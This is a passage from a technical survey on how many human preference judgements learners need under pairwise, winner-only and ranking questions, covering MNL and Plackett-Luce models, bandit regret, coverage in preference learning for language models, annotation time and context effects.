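questions, up to a further logarithm of $1/(1-w_i)$, where $W_K$ is the sum of the $K$ largest weights. Since exact identification means $\varepsilon=0$, the worst-case formula $N/\varepsilon^2$ would give no guarantee at all.

The factor $W_K/K$ determines the benefit of larger sets. If all the weights are close to 1, $W_K$ is close to $K$, so the factor is close to 1 and larger sets give almost no benefit. If one item has weight 1 and the others have almost none, $W_K$ stays near 1 and the factor falls to about $1/K$. For ten options, the factor is 0.99 when the other nine weights are 0.99, and 0.11 when they are 0.01.

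The algorithm works in rounds. Each round finds a good reference item, shows it in groups with all the remaining items, and discards those that clearly lose to it. The tolerance halves each round, so the weakest items are discarded early and only close contenders remain for the later rounds, which need more queries. If each query returns a ranking of the top $m$ items instead of a single choice, the number of queries needed falls by a factor of $m$. The paper also proves lower bounds of the same order.

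The change-of-measure lemma shows the same effect. Suppose the best of 100 items has weight 1 and the other 99 share a lower weight. In each altered instance, the weight of one of the 99 is raised to just above 1. The table gives the resulting lower bounds for finding the best item with an error probability of 5% (own calculations).

| Weight of the other 99 items | Pairs | Best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
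| 0.99 | 10.4 million | 5.8 million |
| 0.01 | 81 | 14 |

In the easy case, sets of ten reduce the bound nearly sixfold. An item with weight 1 would win 92% of the time against nine items with weight 0.01, so a loss is strong evidence that an item does not have weight 1. Each answer gives the learner this evidence about nine items at once. When all the weights are nearly equal, raising an item to the top barely changes its chance of winning, so each answer gives almost no evidence about any particular item.

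Chen, Li and Mao (2018) had already studied a related problem in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking under the Multinomial Logit Model*. As Saha and Gopalan describe it, the learner must identify a given number of top items exactly from winner-only answers, and the number of questions it needs depends on the items' actual weights. Such results are more useful than worst-case bounds when a few options clearly stand out, but a learner cannot calculate the number in advance because it does not yet know the weights.

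## Large utility differences and a "none of these" option

When one option is far better than another, people nearly always choose it. A learner then quickly finds out which option is better, but only slowly how much better. For a pair with utility difference $\Delta$, the information in one answer is the slope of the logistic curve at that point,

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The slope is 0.25 when $\Delta=0$ and close to $e^{-\Delta}$ when $\Delta$ is large. At $\Delta=5$ it is 0.0066, so measuring the difference takes about 38 times as many answers as it would near zero.

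| Utility difference | Better option wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Minimum to tell which is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 404 | 133 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 509 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 952 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million | 1 |

The last column allows a 5% chance of error and assumes the learner knows the size of the difference but not its sign (own calculations). At a difference of 5, the worse option wins about once in 150 comparisons. A learner who asks 150 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it win, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference is infinite.

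Items of intermediate utility can reduce the number of comparisons needed. If two items differ in utility by 5 and a third lies halfway between them, measuring the two smaller differences and adding them takes 5,700 comparisons instead of 15,000. For a difference of 10, three evenly spaced intermediate items reduce the number from 2.2 million to 22,800. The best spacing between items is about 2.4 units of utility, and the total then grows like $\Delta^2$ instead of $e^{\Delta}$ (own calculations). The learner has to know which items lie in between, which usually means asking some questions first.

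### One option far ahead of the other nine

Suppose nine of ten options have utility 0 and the tenth has utility 5, similar to the earlier example with a dominant item. Compared with ten options of equal utility, the total information in a winner-only answer falls from 0.90 to 0.11, while the total for a full ranking falls only from 7.07 to 6.23. The table separates the information about the nine ordinary options from the information about the leader (own calculations).

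| What the learner wants to know | Winner of ten | Full ranking of ten | Direct comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between two ordinary options, no leader present | 0.050 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| The same difference, with the leader present | 0.0032 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| The leader's advantage over the others | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.0066 |

As before, a full ranking puts the ordinary options in order, so it loses almost no information about them. Asking for just the best two in order raises the total information from 0.11 to 0.95. If all ten options were similar, it would only double the total.

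The later places in a ranking add little information about the leader's advantage, since the leader is usually no longer among the remaining options. But asking for only the winner among all ten options gives eight times as much information about that advantage as comparing the leader with one rival, because any of the nine rivals can produce an upset. For nearly equal options, a larger set gave less than twice as much information.

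The choice of questions matters more when utilities are far apart. The next table shows how many pairwise questions a learner needs to reach a total squared error of 1 over 100 items, as in the earlier comparison of graphs (own calculations).

| Comparison graph | All items similar | One item ahead by 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair | 19,600 | 27,000 |
| Star around an ordinary item | 38,800 | 53,200 |
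| Star around the leading item | 38,800 | 1,460,000 |

When the learner compares every pair, only the leader's utility is hard to measure. If the learner instead compares the other items only with the leader, every answer is predictable. A strong item is therefore a poor reference for measuring utilities, although it works well for a learner who only needs to discard weak items.

### Why theorems need a bound on the utilities

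Shah and colleagues give a short proof that the worst-case error is infinite without a bound $B$. For any utilities that are not all equal, consider the outcome in which the better item wins all $T$ comparisons. The better item wins each comparison with probability at least one half, so this outcome has probability at least $2^{-T}$. Multiplying all the utilities by a large number $c$ makes the outcome more likely. The learner's estimate after seeing it stays the same, but the true utilities move arbitrarily far from that estimate as $c$ grows. The expected error is therefore unbounded for any fixed number of questions.

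The argument also applies to larger sets, because the best of $K$ options is chosen with probability at least $1/K$, and the correct full ranking is at least as likely as any other (own argument).

For finite $B$, the same paper's lower bound on design-norm error for pairs falls as $B$ grows, while its upper bound rises. When utility differences can reach 5, the lower bound is 38 times smaller than for differences near zero, and the printed upper bound on the expected error is about 1,400 times larger (own calculation). The fall in the lower bound comes from the proof, since raising $B$ only adds possible true utilities and so can never make the worst case easier. The earlier proof for shared features avoided this loss by using only candidates with small utilities.

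The upper bound rises partly because the number of choices needed does increase, as the star around the leading item shows. Whether a learner needs exponentially many choices depends on what it has to learn and which questions it can ask.

### Exponential costs that may come from the proof

Guarantees for learning from preferences with shared features often contain a factor that grows exponentially with $B$. Lee and colleagues remove this factor from the leading term of their bound for rankings and attribute the factor to loose analysis in earlier work.

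The argument relies on the learner returning the option with the highest estimated utility. If that option is not the best, its true utility falls short of the best option's by at most the error in the estimated difference between them. Once that error is below 1, the learner only has to distinguish options whose utilities differ by less than 1. For such differences, the logistic slope is at least about 0.197, close to its maximum of 0.25, however large the utilities themselves are.

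The proof treats the rounds before the estimates are this accurate separately, as warm-up rounds. Lee and colleagues use this division only in the proof and leave the algorithm unchanged. The warm-up rounds account for the large, faster-shrinking term in their guarantee. With rank breaking this term is of order $d^2e^{6B}/T$, and the leading term $d/\sqrt{KT}$ becomes the larger one only when

$$T > d^2K\,e^{12B},$$

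ignoring constants and logarithms. For $d=100$, $K=10$ and $B=1$, this is 16 billion rankings, and each further unit of $B$ multiplies the number by 163,000 (own calculation).

No lower bound shows that a learner who can choose its questions must face such a dependence on $B$. With a finite list of $N$ options, the learner can ignore the features and use one of Saha and Gopalan's algorithms for finding a near-best item, whose guarantees do not depend on $B$. The number of choices needed then has a factor of $N$ instead of a factor based on $d$.

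*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* has a similar warm-up phase for pairs, where the goal is to predict the preferred response in every pair of a given pool. The learner first needs a rough estimate of $\theta$, and the length of this phase is inversely proportional to the smallest logistic slope in the pool. For ten features, 100 pairs and a 5% error probability, the published formula gives at least 2.5 million comparisons if the utilities within every pair are close, and 95 million if one pair has a utility difference of 5 (own calculation). The learner must also know a lower limit on the smallest slope in advance.

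After the warm-up, the number of comparisons depends mainly on

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{\|z\|^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{(z^\top\theta)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of questions given to each pair, $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting Fisher information per question, and $z$ is a pair's difference vector. The fraction divides the variance of an estimated utility difference by the square of the true difference, so it is large for pairs that are hard to rank. The paper proves that $\rho^*$ is at most $1/(8\kappa)$ times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, where $\kappa$ is the logistic slope at the largest utility difference in the pool. This factor is 0.5 when the largest difference is near zero, 19 when it is 5 and about 2,750 when it is 10.

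A single pair of options shows that the algorithm's guarantee is looser than the lower bound when the utility difference is large. As the difference rises from 5 to 10, $\rho^*$ rises from 6.0 to 220, while the quantity in the lower bound falls from 1.5 to 1.4 (own calculations). The guarantee gets worse as the question gets easier because $\rho^*$ uses the slope of the choice-probability curve at the true difference, where the curve is nearly flat. To rule out the opposite preference, the learner only has to reject differences of zero or less, and a few answers favoring the same option are enough for that.

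The same paper also proposes a greedy method that drops pairs once the sign of their utility difference is clear. For each remaining pair, it computes how far the confidence interval for the difference extends on each side of zero and takes the smaller distance. It then selects the pair for which this distance is largest. In one example, $d$ pairs each involve a separate feature, and all have a utility difference of 1 except the last, whose difference is a small $\varepsilon$. A method that tries to reduce uncertainty equally everywhere needs order $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithms, while the greedy method needs order $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are 10,000 and 200 before constants.

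Both results in the paper concern pairs of options. The lower bound extends directly to sets of $K$ options by replacing the KL divergence of a pairwise answer with that of a winner or a ranking. The comparison with $\rho^*$ is harder to extend, because the information in a larger set depends on all the choice probabilities rather than on a single slope.

### Choices collected from a poor policy

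A learner needs exponentially many choices when it cannot control the options and the important ones rarely appear. This can happen with language models. A model, called the base policy, generates two responses to a prompt, a person picks one, and the learner later trains on a fixed collection of such choices.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for this case. The learner wants to reach a target policy that gives response $i$ probability proportional to

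$$\pi_0(i)\,e^{u_i/\gamma},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\gamma$ controls how far the target may move away from it. In their hard case, the base policy strongly favours one response and the target is nearly uniform. If utilities differ by up to $B$, the expected KL divergence between the target and the learner's policy is at least of order

$$\frac{e^{B/\gamma}}{T}$$

once $T$ is large enough. The exponent contains $B/\gamma$, so even moderate utilities can be costly if $\gamma$ is small.

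Suppose there are ten responses and $B/\gamma=5$. The base policy generates its most likely response 94.3% of the time and each of the others 0.64% of the time. In 89% of the questions, the two responses are the same, so the answer gives no information. Each of the other nine is paired with a different response in one question in 79, compared with one in 5.6 if the base policy were uniform (own calculations).

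Kim and colleagues measure this problem by coverage. They compare the covariance of the features under the target policy with the covariance under the base policy and take the largest ratio over all directions. This ratio is 15.7 in the example and grows like $e^{B/\gamma}$ for a fixed number of responses.

Two earlier results describe how long a learner may wait before it sees a good response. As Kim and colleagues explain, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), by Foster and colleagues, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), by Xie and colleagues, both use a case with two responses where the base policy almost never generates the better one. Any learner that starts from this policy needs roughly as many samples as the coverage ratio, even if it can update the policy as it goes. With $B/\gamma=10$, the better response appears in about one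 pair in 11,000 (own calculation). The newer bound adds the rate at which the error falls after the learner first sees a good response.

Larger choice sets reduce the number of rankings needed in proportion to their size, but that number still grows exponentially in $B/\gamma$. If the base policy generates ten responses for each question instead of two, the better response appears in one question in 2,200. A response with probability $q$ appears on average $Kq$ times among $K$ independent draws. Each appearance in a ranking gives at most one unit of information about the response's utility, so the learner still needs on the order of $e^{B/\gamma}/K$ rankings to estimate that utility (own calculation).

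Changing how the model explores can sometimes replace extra draws. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* adds an exploration term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this version used two responses per prompt and performed about as well as a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses, which used four times as much data. A preference model, rather than people, provided the labels.

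Kim and colleagues also show that updating the policy between batches helps, because each new policy covers the target better and its responses are more informative. They find that this takes order $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, where $C$ is the coverage ratio and $\varepsilon$ the target error, compared with $C/\varepsilon^2$ for a fixed dataset. The logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ when answers are noisy, because the van Trees bound, which also covers adaptive learners, requires order $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers (own check). Better sampling can remove the factor $C$ from the fixed-dataset rate, but not the $1/\varepsilon^2$.

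Kim and colleagues give a method that chooses informative pairs by optimal design before training. It avoids the dependence on coverage with only two rounds of data, so fixing the questions in advance does not by itself explain the exponential growth in the number of choices needed.

A related difficulty is that a shop's past data may not include the best set of products to display. *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL* describes a 2025 method whose guarantee depends on how often the data contain exactly that set. This is a severe requirement when there are many possible sets. It also seems stronger than necessary under the MNL model, because answers about other sets with similar features give information about the same $\theta$.

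### Adding "none of these"

A customer in a shop can leave without buying anything. Researchers add this outside option to the MNL model by giving it a known weight $v_0$, the exponential of its utility. If the shop displays a set $S$, the customer buys nothing with probability

$$p_0=\frac{v_0}{v_0+\sum_{j\in S}e^{u_j}}.$$

The outside option fixes the zero point of the utility scale. Adding 5 to the utility of every product changes the answers, because more customers buy something. The learner can therefore find out whether people like the products at all, as well as which ones they prefer.

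A shop usually tries to minimize regret, the revenue it loses while it learns. Regret includes the loss from every question, whereas the suboptimality gap measures only the loss from the final choice.

Lee and Oh (2024), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, determine the best possible regret for products with $d$ shared features, up to logarithms. If all products earn the same revenue and $v_0=1$, it is of order

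$$d\sqrt{T/K}.$$

If revenues differ between products, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, whatever $K$ is. The paper's algorithm achieves both rates. The factor $1/K$ in the older lower bound, which assumed equal revenues, was therefore partly an artefact.

Dividing the equal-revenue rate by $T$ gives an average loss of $d/\sqrt{KT}$ per customer. This is the same rate as the suboptimality gap for full rankings of $K$ options, but for a different reason. A full ranking gives more information as $K$ grows, while in the shop the loss falls because customers choose the outside option less often as the number of products increases.

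For any $v_0$, the regret under equal revenues is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{v_0K}}{v_0+K}\;d\sqrt T .$$

When all products have utility 0, the fraction equals $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$, the standard deviation of the customer's decision to buy or not. A simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose the $K$ products on display have identical features and the same unknown utility $u$. Each customer gives the shop $p_0(1-p_0)$ units of information about $u$, so after $T$ customers the standard error is

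$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T\,p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

An error in $u$ changes the estimated purchase probability by $p_0(1-p_0)$ times the error. Multiplying this factor by the typical error in $u$ gives a typical revenue error of $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/T}$ per customer, or $\sqrt{T\,p_0(1-p_0)}$ over all $T$ customers (own calculation). As $p_0$ falls toward zero, the shop learns less about $u$, but the revenue error still shrinks because nearly every customer buys something anyway.

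When $v_0$ grows in proportion to $K$, the formula does not fall with $K$, even though the shop still gets feedback about $K$ products each time. This does not fit the different intuition offered by Lee and Oh, that larger sets give feedback about more products. The table gives the factor in front of $d\sqrt T$.

| Products on display | $v_0=1$ | $v_0=K$ | $v_0=100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
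| 10 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last column, most customers buy nothing, and regret rises with $K$ because more products mean more revenue at stake. Relative to that revenue, regret falls like $\sqrt{v_0/K}$ in every case where $v_0$ is fixed (own calculations).

The value of $v_0$ also explains why some older results seemed to disagree. Lee and Oh point out that the lower bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$ for separate products assumes $v_0=K$, while work with shared features usually sets $v_0=1$.

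When products earn different revenues, the best display may contain very few of them. Suppose one product earns 1 per sale, nine others earn 0.1, and all ten have utility 0, as does the outside option. Displaying only the first product earns 0.50 per customer, but displaying all ten earns only 0.17, because most buyers choose one of the other nine (own calculation). The shop would therefore lose revenue if it used a large display to make customers choose the outside option less often.

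*Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) finds a similar effect in a related model, where regret is smaller if the choice probabilities are nearly flat around the best action. It also notes that any method has zero regret when every possible outcome has the same reward. The same is true for a shop if customers always buy something and all products earn the same amount.

Later bounds for these problems depend less on $B$. *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Lee and Oh, 2025) proves a confidence bound of order $\sqrt{d\log t}+B\sqrt d$ after $t$ rounds, in which the $B$ term does not grow with $t$.

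### When most people choose "none"

Many visitors to a shop or website choose nothing. Karpov and Zhang (2020), in *Instance-Sensitive Algorithms for Pure Exploration in Multinomial Logit Bandit*, assume that this "none of these" option is at least as popular as any single product. They study how many customers a shop needs before it can identify the display with the highest revenue, without counting the revenue lost while learning.

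Their simpler algorithm shows one product at a time, so every question compares a product with "none". These comparisons form a star graph with "none", the outside option, at its centre. If each product has a weight of 0.01, people buy it about 1% of the time, so almost every answer is predictable.

Showing ten such products together helps a great deal. Each one still wins 0.9% of the time, so the total information about the ten utilities is 9.2 times as high as with a single product (own calculation). Karpov and Zhang's second algorithm uses larger displays and has a better guarantee. Each product has a gap $g_i$, which measures how clearly it belongs inside or outside the best display. The first guarantee is of order

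$$K^2\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{1}{g_i^2}$$

up to logarithms. The second replaces each 1 in the sum by $v_i+1/K$, where $v_i$ is the product's weight, and adds a term for the smallest gap. With weights of 0.01 and $K=10$, the sum is nine times smaller.

Their lower bound is this second quantity with the leading factor $K^2$ replaced by $1/K^2$, so the two differ by a factor of order $K^4$, apart from logarithms. For displays of ten products, $K^4$ is 10,000. The bounds therefore determine how the number of customers depends on the gaps when $K$ is small, but not how it depends on $K$.

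### Regret without an outside option

*Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) studies a learner who shows up to $K$ of $N$ items and observes only which one wins. There is no "none of these" option. The learner's loss in each round is the best item's weight minus the average weight of the displayed items, so the loss is zero only when the learner shows the best item alone.

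Scale the weights so that the best item has weight 1, and suppose the other items share a weight $w<1$. For any learner that eventually shows the best item nearly all the time, the regret grows at least like

$$(N-1)\,\frac{w}{1-w}\,\log T .$$

The bound does not depend on $K$, for the same reason as in the search for a near-best item. Saha and Gopalan also give an algorithm with regret of the same order. With winner-only answers, the algorithm never needs to show more than two items at a time.

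If the person ranks the best $m$ items, both the lower bound and the algorithm's regret fall by a factor of $m$. For 100 items with $w=0.9$, the formula gives a regret of about 12,300 after a million rounds if the person picks only the winner, and about 1,370 if they rank the best nine of ten (own calculations).

This is consistent with the shop result, where larger displays reduce regret when revenues are equal. The shop earns the same from every sale, so weak products do little harm once a customer is almost certain to buy something. In Saha and Gopalan's problem, every weak item in the set lowers the learner's reward, however large the set is. The two regrets also grow differently with $T$ because the logarithmic rate applies to a fixed set of weights, while $\sqrt T$ is the worst case over utilities that may become harder to tell apart as $T$ grows.

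### When the rewards change every round

All these results assume that people's preferences stay the same. *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi and Papini, 2026) drops this assumption and lets an adversary set a reward between 0 and 1 for every item in every round. The learner shows exactly $K$ of the $N$ items and earns the sum of their rewards. Each shown item wins with probability proportional to its reward. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed set.

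Winner-only answers are then useless in the worst case, and the regret is of order $T$ even if the learner also sees the winner's reward. The proof uses two situations that produce the same feedback but have different best sets.

A small example shows how this can happen when the learner sees only the winner's name. Three items have the following rewards, and each kind of round occurs half the time:

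| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation 1, first kind of round | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Situation 1, second kind of round | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Situation 2, first kind of round | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Situation 2, second kind of round | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For each kind of round, the ratios between the three rewards are the same in both situations, so the winners follow the same distribution. But A has an average reward of 0.5 in the first situation and 0.3 in the second, while B has 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The best pair is A and C in the first situation, and B and C in the second. The learner can't distinguish the two situations with any amount of data, so it loses at least 0.1 per round on average in one of them (own example).

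Seeing both the winner and the total reward of the displayed set solves the problem. An item wins with probability equal to its share of the total, so crediting the whole total to the winner and nothing to the others gives each displayed item its true reward on average. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini use this estimate to achieve regret of order $K\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithms, and prove a matching lower bound. The regret is of order $K^{3/2}\sqrt{NT}$ if the learner sees only the total, and $\sqrt{KNT}$ if it sees every displayed item's reward. For $K=10$, seeing the winner as well as the total thus reduces the regret by a factor of about three, and seeing every displayed item's reward would reduce it by another factor of about three.

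The outside option can make changing preferences much harder to handle. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini cite a 2021 lower bound by Han and colleagues for a shop whose customers' preferences can change arbitrarily and who may buy nothing. Even if every product earns the same revenue, the regret is at least of order

$$\sqrt{(N/K)^K\,T}.$$

For 100 products and displays of ten, this is $100{,}000\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, this is larger than $T$ for the first ten billion customers, so no method can guarantee a small average loss before then. Lee and Oh avoid this exponential factor because the weights $\theta$ that people give to the products' features stay fixed, even though the available products can change arbitrarily from one customer to the next.

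## What the bounds leave out about people

The lower bounds count questions, so ranking ten long texts counts the same as choosing between two pictures. The bounds also assume that a person's judgement is equally noisy however many options they see, and that everyone follows the same MNL model.

### When a longer question is worth the time

Let $c(K)$ be the time a person needs for a question with $K$ options, divided by the time for a pair. A larger question pays if it adds information faster than it adds time. For nearly equal options with separate utilities, the information totals from earlier give the break-even points:

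$$c(K)<2(K-H_K)\ \text{ for a full ranking},\qquad c(K)<2\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\ \text{ for a winner-only answer}.$$

Two extreme assumptions give a rough range for $c(K)$. If people spend all their time reading, $c(K)=K/2$. If reading takes no time and every mental comparison takes as long as a pairwise question, $c(K)$ is at least $\log_2(K!)$ on average, because sorting $K$ options takes at least that many comparisons (own calculations).

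| $K$ | Break-even, full ranking | Break-even, winner-only | Time if reading is everything | Time if comparing is everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 21.8 |

Full rankings do much better than pairs in the first case and worse in the second. In a mixture of the two, a ranking of ten breaks even with pairs when reading takes up 46% of the time for a pair, and a ranking of four breaks even at 29%. In the reading case, asking only for the winner from a set of $K$ options does worse than asking about pairs at every $K$ above 2, unless the options share a long prompt that people read only once. With four options, the prompt would have to take more than twice as long to read as one response (own calculations).

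Reading probably takes up much of the time when texts are long. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query, and only 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. At the first rate, about 210 seconds per response, ranking ten responses would take 35 minutes, and few people would stay attentive that long. Short items take much less time. *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) budgets 30 seconds for a task with four expressions.

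*Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) timed the same judgement at several set sizes, which neither of those papers did. During a reform of Finland's off-road traffic law, 308 people ranked proposals on 41 topics. The time per implied pairwise comparison fell as people ranked more proposals together, which the paper estimates could cut total evaluation time by up to two-thirds. That estimate counts each implied comparison separately, although comparisons from the same ranking share noise. If each implied comparison took a third of the time it takes when people judge pairs, a ranking of five would yield 1.6 times as much information per minute as pairs, instead of three times as much. A ranking of ten would yield slightly less than pairs (own calculation).

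Workers can also refuse large questions. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were given 40 squares to sort by size in groups of 5, 10 or 20. Groups of 5 and 10 both produced a perfect order. The job took 0.3 hours with groups of 5 and over an hour with groups of 10, even though groups of 10 need only about a quarter as many tasks. The researchers stopped the version with groups of 20 after several hours because workers were leaving the tasks unfinished. These times matter to anyone with a deadline, but they include the wait for someone to accept a task, so they do not give $c(K)$.

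Larger questions did help in an experiment on similarity. For *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) showed workers one photograph of food and a grid of 4 to 16 others, and asked which of the others would taste most similar to the first. The median time rose with the size of the grid and the number of pictures to pick. Each comparison implied by the workers' picks was less informative than one drawn at random, but a grid of 16 with four picks still gave the most accurate map of tastes per dollar. The researchers paid the same for a large grid as for a small one, so part of the saving came from workers doing more for the same money. They also simulated the separate comparisons they used as a baseline, because collecting them would have cost too much.

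*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten experts gave feedback on the movements of a simulated one-legged robot, spending 21 minutes with each of two tools. One tool showed pairs of video clips. The other let the experts explore all the clips and compare one group with another, which yields many preferences at once. The group tool produced 86.7% more preferences with a lower error rate (10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs), but the experts found it more tiring.

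That gain disappears if an implied preference from a group carries less than 54% of the information in a separate comparison (own calculation). The study's simulations suggest that implied preferences do carry less information. When an algorithm chose the groups and each method could supply only a fixed number of preferences, robots trained on group comparisons performed worse than those trained on pairs. Robots trained on groups that simulated users chose themselves performed better than both, so the choice of comparisons mattered as well as their number.

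### Errors and the advice to stop at seven

More options may also make people less accurate. If the noise in each judgement grows by a factor of $s$, the information about utilities falls by a factor of $s^2$. If time is proportional to the number of options, a ranking of ten loses its advantage over pairs once the noise is 68% larger, and a ranking of four loses it once the noise is 38% larger (own calculation).

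*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that workers' accuracy typically falls when they compare many items at a time. Shah and colleagues expect the same, and cite Saaty and Ozdemir's (2003) recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options. The recommendation rests on psychological research, going back to Miller (1956), on how much information people can store and process at once. This is a reason for caution with large sets, but it does not identify the $K$ that gives the most information per minute. Seven is best treated as a rule of thumb, because someone who can see all the options on a screen has less to remember, and sorting ten squares by size is easier than ranking ten essays.

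Noise is already large with two options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had first called it slightly better.

Such repeat tests also give an estimate of the information in each answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with independent noise on each occasion contradicts themselves with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the Fisher information in one answer. The two agreement rates would then correspond to information of about 0.13 for strong preferences and 0.21 for slight ones (own calculation, which ignores the option to call the responses equally good). Slight preferences are therefore more useful for measuring a utility difference if the inconsistency comes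 from close utilities, but much less informative if it comes from inattention. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing reward models, which is sensible when the test needs clear right answers.

Discussion between annotators can reduce the noise. In *EditScore* (2025), two experts ranked five edited images together and talked until they agreed, which raised one measure of agreement between annotators by about 12%. But the two experts could have each produced a ranking instead. Under the Plackett-Luce model, two separate rankings contain twice the information of one, so discussion has to at least halve the noise variance to be as informative (own calculation).

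### Similar options and other context effects

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails when options are near-copies. Suppose people are evenly split between responses A and B, and the learner adds B′, which is B with one word changed. Anyone who prefers B to A also prefers B′ to A. In a three-way question, people choose A half the time and split the other half evenly between B and B′. Fitting MNL to these choices gives A an apparent advantage over B of $\log 2$, or 0.69, because A is chosen twice as often. If the question instead contains A and nine versions of B, the apparent advantage is $\log 9$, or 2.2.

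The error depends on how the learner asks questions and fits the model. The table assumes that the learner gets unlimited answers and that people order B and B′ at random (own calculations).

| Questions and method | Estimated advantage of A over B |
| --- | --- |
| Pairs | 0 |
| Winner of three, MNL likelihood | +0.69 |
| Ranking of three, Plackett-Luce likelihood | −0.25 |
| Ranking of three, rank breaking | 0 |

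The full likelihood errs in the opposite direction because A comes last half the time, which is more often than Plackett-Luce predicts for an item as good as the others. Rank breaking gets the right answer because it uses only how often A beats B. It loses some precision when the model is correct, but here it avoids an error that more data would not remove. This matters for language models because responses sampled from one model can be very similar.

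Despite this kind of failure, a lower bound proved for MNL still holds for any class of models that contains MNL, for the same goal and questions, because the worst case over the whole class is at least as bad as the worst case over MNL. The matching upper bounds may fail. In the example with B′, the MNL lower bound keeps falling like $1/T$, while the estimate from three-way questions stays 0.69 away from the truth. The lower bound does not carry over to an alternative that excludes MNL. As noted earlier, the winner among ten options, relative to a pair, is worth more than twice as much under Gaussian noise as under MNL.

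Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, study a larger class that does contain MNL. In their context-dependent model, every item $j$ in the set raises or lowers the appeal of item $i$ by an amount $c_{ij}$:

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}c_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{k\in S}\exp\big(\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne k}c_{kj}\big)}.$$

If $c_{ij}=-u_j$ for every $i$, the formula reduces to MNL. In general it has $N(N-1)-1$ free parameters, compared with $N-1$ for MNL. With ten items, that is 89 parameters instead of 9, still far fewer than the 4,097 needed to describe choices with no restrictions. With 100 items, it is 9,899 instead of 99.

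Seshadri and colleagues prove that the squared error of maximum likelihood is at most of order $N^2/T$, multiplied by a constant that depends on $B$, the largest set and the design. They do not give a matching lower bound, but one follows from the trace argument. When all choices are equally likely, one winner-only answer about at most five items has total information of at most 3.2, shared among all the parameters. With 100 items and context effects, an unbiased estimator therefore needs at least 309,000 questions for a typical error of 0.1 per parameter. Under MNL, about 12,300 five-way questions are enough (own calculations). Allowing for context effects thus multiplies the number of questions by about $N/(K-1)$, which is 25 here.

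The learner also has to vary the size of the sets. Seshadri and colleagues prove that winner-only answers from sets of a single size can never determine the parameters of the context-dependent model. Suppose people choose among A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. MNL implies that A would beat B eight times out of nine, but the context-dependent model can fit the same three-way choices with any probability that A beats B. A learner that always shows $K$ options therefore has to assume IIA, without being able to test it, when it predicts choices from smaller sets.

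Real choices depart from MNL. The same paper tests IIA on surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 5,029 choices of how to get to work and 3,157 of how to get to a shopping centre, and rejects it with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. A smaller version of the context-dependent model describes each item by two vectors of length $r$, so 100 items with $r=2$ need about 400 parameters. It predicted held-out choices better than both MNL and the full model, which suggests that a few patterns account for most of the context effects. No one has yet proved that this version needs fewer answers than the full model, although its parameter count makes that likely.

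With shared features, the context can change the weights $\theta$. Seshadri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save 5 dollars. More people said yes when the item cost 10 dollars than when it cost 120, a difference that a single $\theta$ with one weight for money and one for time cannot produce.

### People who disagree

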